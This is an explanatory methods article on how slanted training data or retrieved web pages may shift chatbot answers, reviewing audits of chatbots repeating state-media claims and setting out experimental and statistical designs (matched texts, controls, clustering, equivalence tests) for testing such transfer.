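A chatbot with web search may give a slanted answer because of the pages it has just found, its training, or both. Its citations do not reliably show which. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims came from Gemini, which never cited a Pravda site. Gemini may have drawn on other pages, relied on its training or guessed. The researchers also note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. In a Washington University in St. Louis study reported by NPR, the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

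Dates sometimes help show where a false claim came from. A model cannot have learned in pretraining about events after its training data ended, so a detailed false account of last week's news probably came from a search or from the user's own question. Even then, training influences how the model words its searches, which pages it relies on and whether it challenges a false premise. Wack and other researchers found that models may answer such questions much better once fact-checking articles enter their training data. A good score in an audit may therefore reflect reliable search results, good training or both.

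NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a narrative than in answers that succeeded. The sources may have caused those failures. But the failures may also have involved obscure topics, on which there are few reliable pages and Claude has little relevant knowledge. In that case, removing the state-aligned pages might not improve its answers.

The language of a question makes it even harder to separate the effect of retrieved pages from that of training data. In one test, NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Mandarin about the petition against Taiwan's president, and the chatbot cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, to support the false claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. A question in Mandarin tends to retrieve pages in Mandarin, but the answer also draws on what the model learned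 from Mandarin text, including the state media that Waight and colleagues found in training data. NPR and Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions only in English, so their rates may not apply to other languages.

The French newspaper *Les Echos* reported that Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. According to Euronews (2025), Mistral attributed the problems to differences between assistants with and without web search, but that explanation doesn't settle how much search contributes. NewsGuard, NPR, and Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots much as users encounter them, which is sensible for estimating what people might read, but none of them repeated the questions on the same models with search switched off.

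## Study designs that can confirm or refute transfer

Repeating an audit with search switched off would show how much retrieval changes a chatbot's answers, but not how much of the change comes from slant. To isolate the effect of slant, a researcher has to compare answers based on texts that differ in slant but are otherwise as similar as possible.

To test whether newspaper articles about a government's planned high-speed railway slant a model's answers, a researcher can train copies of the model on different sets of articles, or give each copy a different set in its input, and then ask every copy the same questions.

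### Matching the texts

Two of the sets should take opposite sides and match in topic, length and date. If the favourable articles are mostly about journey times and the hostile ones mostly about cost, the copies may differ more in the facts they learned than in the side they favour. If the articles on one side are twice as long, the copy trained on that side gets twice as much training. If the estimated cost doubled between 2020 and 2025 and most of the favourable articles are from 2020, the copy trained on them may quote a lower cost only because its information is old.

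Among real articles, the closest match is between two newspapers' reports of the same event in the same week, though the newspapers may still differ in quality and style. A language model can write texts that match more closely. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Claude wrote all versions of an answer in a single request so that they would differ only in stance or tone. Synthetic articles are less like real web text, so a result that holds for both kinds of article is more convincing than one shown for only one kind.

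A third set should be a neutral control on the same topic, which the experiments on COVID-19 articles lacked. The control separates the effect of slant from the effect of topic and shows which side's slant carried over. Without it, a one-point gap between the two opposed copies could mean that each moved half a point or that only one moved.

People may disagree about which articles are neutral, so raters from both sides can check them before training. The researcher can also report the difference between the two opposed copies, which does not depend on the neutral set. Waight and colleagues could not make this comparison in their experiment with scripted news because they had no set of articles critical of the Chinese government.

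### Separating facts from register

Opposing articles usually differ in both facts and tone, so comparing them cannot show which of the two transfers. A two-by-two design can separate their effects. The researcher lists true facts that favour the railway and true facts that count against it, then writes up each list in both an academic and a promotional register. The table gives invented average scores for the four versions, on a scale from −2 (strongly against the railway) to +2 (strongly in favour).

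| | Academic register | Promotional register |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Unfavourable facts | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Changing the facts from unfavourable to favourable raises the answers' scores by 0.6 points in the academic register and 0.8 in the promotional one, an average of 0.7. Promotional wording raises scores by 0.3 points when the facts are favourable but only 0.1 when they are unfavourable, an average of 0.2. A study that compared only promotional articles for the railway with academic articles against it would find a gap of 0.9 points, but could not determine how much came from the facts and how much from the wording.

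The design works only if both versions in a row contain the same facts. The wellness-style answers about food safety did not meet this condition. Annotators can check it by splitting each version into atomic facts and comparing the lists. The result would also help people who run chatbots, because rewriting retrieved pages in plain language would remove much of the slant if it came mostly from register, but the chatbot would need different pages if it came mostly from the facts.

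### Doses, distant topics and unrelated questions

A study that tests only one amount of slanted text may find a difference by chance, or miss a real effect because the amount was too small. Testing several amounts guards against both. Ideally, the researcher keeps the total number of articles fixed and replaces neutral ones with slanted ones in steps, say from none to 10%, 50% and 100%. Adding slanted articles without removing neutral ones would also increase the amount of training on the topic.

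The effect may not grow steadily with the length of the text. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models 51 political survey questions before and after the models read long conservative or progressive texts. They then varied the length of four of these texts. Answers generally kept shifting as the two conservative texts grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with the two progressive texts, a shift usually appeared early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they may have had less room to move that way.

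Including a neutral text would have made this experiment more informative. After reading, GPT-5 changed its answers to 13.5% of the questions, but the net shift towards the texts' side was only 7.2 percentage points for conservative texts and 1.4 for progressive ones. Many changes cancelled each other out, and some would probably have happened if the researchers had asked the same questions twice without a text.

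To learn how far slant spreads, the researcher also asks about topics that the articles never mention, such as prison sentences. A shift in the model's answers on these topics cannot come from repeating the articles. The researcher has to confirm that the topics are absent, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* did so by reading the training answers and searching them for keywords.

Questions unrelated to the slant, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, serve as a negative control. In the same study, answers to these questions moved 0.27 towards the scientific end of the judge's scale after scientific food-safety training and 0.59 towards the credulous end after pseudoscientific training. An opinion about jigsaw puzzles is a poor measure of credulity, so without this control a researcher could mistake a change of tone for a broad shift in beliefs.

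### Blind scoring and preregistration

Raters who know which copy of the model wrote an answer may see the slant they expect. Hiding the labels is not always enough, because an answer that mentions "the railway association's report" reveals its source. The researcher can remove such phrases before raters score the stance, and score attribution separately. Translation served the same purpose in Waight and colleagues' comparison of answers to Chinese and English questions.

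The labels on the texts and questions also need blind checks. Six language models from six companies relabelled the music answers and forced-choice options in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals in 92% of 3,107 forced-choice judgements.

An LLM judge can be less reliable for some models' answers than for others'. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, the three judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.70 to 0.79 on answers from open-weight models, but only at 0.44 to 0.62 on answers from closed ones. Researchers can estimate a judge's errors and correct for them by having people label a random sample of answers. Waight and colleagues did this, and their estimates barely changed.

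Preregistration helps prevent researchers from mistaking a chance difference for transfer. Slant can be measured in so many ways that one measure may show a difference by chance. With ten independent measures and no real effect, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 40%. Checking the data repeatedly also raises the risk of a false positive. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of a nonexistent effect in which researchers checked the results up to 100 times and stopped at the first significant one. Of these studies, 37.6% produced a false positive.

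A preregistered plan fixes the main measure, the questions, the judge's instructions and the stopping rule. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology articles in which 96% of standard articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues predicted in their plan that effects would be larger in free text than in multiple-choice answers, but the effect of politically loaded terms was larger in multiple-choice answers for nine of the ten models. Because the prediction was public, readers can see that it failed.

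### Repeating or adopting a retrieved text

To test whether a model has adopted the view in retrieved articles or only repeats it, a researcher can ask questions the articles do not answer, such as whether the government should widen a motorway or borrow more for public works. The researcher then asks the same questions of a model given neutral articles and compares the answers.

For each survey question, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest to it in meaning and had the models read what remained. With three conservative texts, Grok 4's answers shifted in 90% of cases both before and after 200 sentences were blanked out, while DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%. The Grok result suggests that a text's general outlook can influence answers even without sentences on the exact topic. However, each percentage is based on only about 30 cases, and a search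 for similar sentences can miss relevant passages.

Adopting a view should also affect what a model does. Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks where their choice of action implied a political stance. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its stated position in 13.0% of cases and its choice of action in 25.6%, so a study that measures only one of these may miss part of the effect. Varying the question also helps. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests planted opinions with paraphrased, affirmative and negated questions. A model that has adopted a view should reject the opposite statement, but one that agrees with whatever the user suggests will accept both.

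In another test, the researcher gets an answer from the model, tells it in a later turn to disregard the articles, and asks again. If the slant remains, that could be a sign that the model has adopted it, while a slant that disappears suggests that the model was relying on the articles.

A test that removes a document to see whether the answer changes can be misread, because models often abandon a conclusion when they lose one of several reasons for it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) had ten open models choose a candidate who had priority over the others, then withdrew the priority, so that the candidate with the highest score should win. The models switched correctly 93.1% of the time when that was a different candidate, but kept the original candidate only 46.7% of the time when that candidate also had the highest score. Brief reasoning raised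 the second figure to 74.5%. A removal test therefore needs to include some claims that the remaining documents still support. If the model drops those too, it is probably reacting to the withdrawal itself.

A slant that remains is ambiguous too, because the model's first answer is still in the conversation. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a document leaving a model's context and its claim surviving in later writing. To test whether the first answer alone can carry the slant, the researcher can paste it into a conversation that never included the articles. If the next answers are just as slanted, the first answer was enough. A new conversation without that answer should show no effect, since retrieval does not change the weights. If the slant still appears, it comes from training, a memory feature or a fresh search.

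The researcher can also ask the model to attribute each claim. For example, a model that credits a jobs forecast to the railway builders who made it can at least distinguish their claim from its own. But users may never ask for attribution, so the researcher should record whether the model's first answer named the source.

A model's account of its sources also needs checking. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Replacing or deleting the document after the model had answered never changed its reply to the second question. The researchers then copied in the internal state that another run had stored while processing the same question and answer with a different document. The reply matched the other run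 in every case they analysed.

The models' replies therefore depended on a trace of how they had produced the answer. But the trace may show only that a supporting document was available. For example, a model that credits a document for its answer that Paris is the capital of France would have given the same answer without it. A safer check is to withhold the document and see whether the claim disappears, as Zhou and colleagues did.

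### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher trains one copy of a model on favourable articles about the railway (text A), one on hostile articles (text B) and one on neutral articles. Each copy answers each of eight questions 20 times, and raters score every answer from −2 to +2 without knowing which copy produced it. The table shows the average for each question.

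| Question about | Text A | Text B | Neutral | A − neutral | B − neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional growth | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Noise | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Ticket prices | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Journey times | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Farmland | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Jobs | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Emissions | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
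| Cost | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| **Mean** | **+0.65** | **+0.10** | **+0.25** | **+0.40** | **−0.15** |

The transfer estimates are +0.40 for text A and −0.15 for text B, the hostile articles. Suppose the model had averaged −0.10 before this training. Training on the subject alone, as in the neutral copy, would then have raised the score by 0.35, while training on the hostile articles would have raised it by only 0.20. The hostile articles therefore probably lowered the score, if they had any effect, although a comparison with the starting point alone would suggest that they made the model more favourable to the railway.

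The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher had picked different questions. It is

SE = *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences in a column and *n* is the number of questions. For text A, *s* is 0.374, so the standard error is 0.374/√8 = 0.132. With eight questions, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.365 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.09 to 0.71. This interval excludes zero, so the favourable slant did transfer in this comparison. For text B the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.10, which leaves the matter open.

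These intervals are clustered by question, so the eight questions count as the independent observations. Treating each of the 160 answers as independent is a common mistake, because answers to the same question resemble one another. If answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 0.5, that mistake would give text B an interval of −0.27 to −0.03, which looks like clear evidence of transfer.

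Subtracting the neutral score question by question also makes the estimate more precise, because the copies tend to lean the same way on the same questions. Comparing the columns without pairing scores by question would more than double text A's standard error, to 0.28.

None of these calculations covers variation between training runs. Two copies of a model trained on the same articles in a different order may give different answers. The researcher should train several copies on each set of articles and check that answers differ much more between sets than between copies trained on the same set.

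### Why more answers cannot replace more questions

It is easy to ask a model the same question a thousand times and much harder to write a thousand good questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why the easy option soon stops helping. For two copies that each give *K* answers to each of *n* questions,

SE² = (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K* + *σ*²_N/*K*) / *n*.

The *σ*² terms measure how much each copy's answers to the same question vary. The *ω*² term measures how much the true difference between the copies varies from question to question. Adding questions shrinks all of these terms, but collecting more answers per question shrinks only the *σ*² terms. In the example, *σ*² is 0.25 for each copy and *ω*² is about 0.115, which gives the following standard errors for text A.

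| Questions | Answers per question | Answers per copy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 0.132 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 0.121 |
| 80 | 2 | 160 | 0.068 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 0.042 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same eight questions reduces the error by only 8%, because even unlimited answers would tell the researcher about only those eight questions. Spreading the original 160 answers over 80 questions reduces the error by almost half and takes no extra computation.

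The additional questions must differ from one another. Ten rewordings of a question about noise are closer to one question than to ten, so they belong in the same cluster. Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, all 40 effects of loaded terms and assumptions were significant in ordinary paired tests, and 38 remained significant after clustering by topic. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations.

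Miller also advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature to make its answers more uniform. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can make scores vary more between questions. In one example, a temperature of zero triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling could achieve.

### Showing that transfer is absent or negligible

The interval for text B includes both zero and −0.40, an effect as large as the estimate for the favourable articles, so it does not show that the hostile articles had no effect. A non-significant result alone does not refute transfer, because a study with few questions will often produce one even when transfer is substantial.

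An equivalence test can refute a claim of transfer. The researcher chooses a margin *ε*, the smallest effect that would matter, and tests

H₀: |transfer| ≥ *ε* against H₁: |transfer| < *ε*.

The researcher now starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, and rejects that assumption only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*ε* and +*ε*. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof.

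With a margin of 0.2, text B fails the test because its 90% interval runs from −0.35 to +0.05, so the experiment has neither confirmed nor refuted transfer from the hostile articles. Suppose the researcher repeats it with 80 new questions and finds an average of −0.05, with the same variation between questions. The 90% interval is now −0.11 to +0.01, which lies within the margin. The researcher can conclude that any transfer from these articles, in this model and at this dose, is too small to matter.

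In a very large study, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. With 800 questions and the same average, the 95% interval would be −0.07 to −0.03, which excludes zero even though the effect is negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses equivalence tests for this reason, since it has more than 11,000 paired trials.

The margin needs a justification. The translation study allowed 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points. A study of slant could use the smallest difference that blind readers notice. *Relative Bias* (2025) instead bases its threshold on how much a group of comparison models differ from one another, but a large slant would then look acceptable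 if those models varied widely.

The researcher also has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the results, since any result counts as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, so it treats them only as evidence against effects larger than the margins, not as proof of equivalence.

### Matching claims to designs

Patra and Jha argue that a result supports a claim only when the claim, the study's design and the statistical method fit together. The table applies this principle to claims about slant. "Within the margin" means the result passes an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

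| Claim | Weakest design that can support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation:** models lean the same way as their training text | Several models with documented corpora that differ clearly in slant, all answering the same questions | A correlation within the margin around zero |
| **Cause:** slant in a text changes a model's answers | Copies of one model that receive either a slanted text or a matched neutral one, over several training runs or sets of documents | A difference between slanted and neutral copies within the margin, even at the highest dose |
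| **Breadth:** the change reaches topics absent from the text | The design for cause, plus questions on absent topics and unrelated questions as a negative control | A clear shift on the text's own topic, but differences within the margin on absent topics |
| **Adoption:** the model uses the view as well as repeating it | The design for cause, plus tasks the text does not cover; for retrieved text, also a removal test that controls for the model's earlier answer | Slanted answers where the model can repeat the text, but differences within the margin on other tasks |
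| **Effect in deployed products:** users receive more slanted answers because of the text | For retrieval, the same product answering a representative sample of users' questions with slanted pages and with matched neutral ones; for training, two versions of the product that differ only in the text, which only its developer can build | A difference within the margin across that sample of questions |
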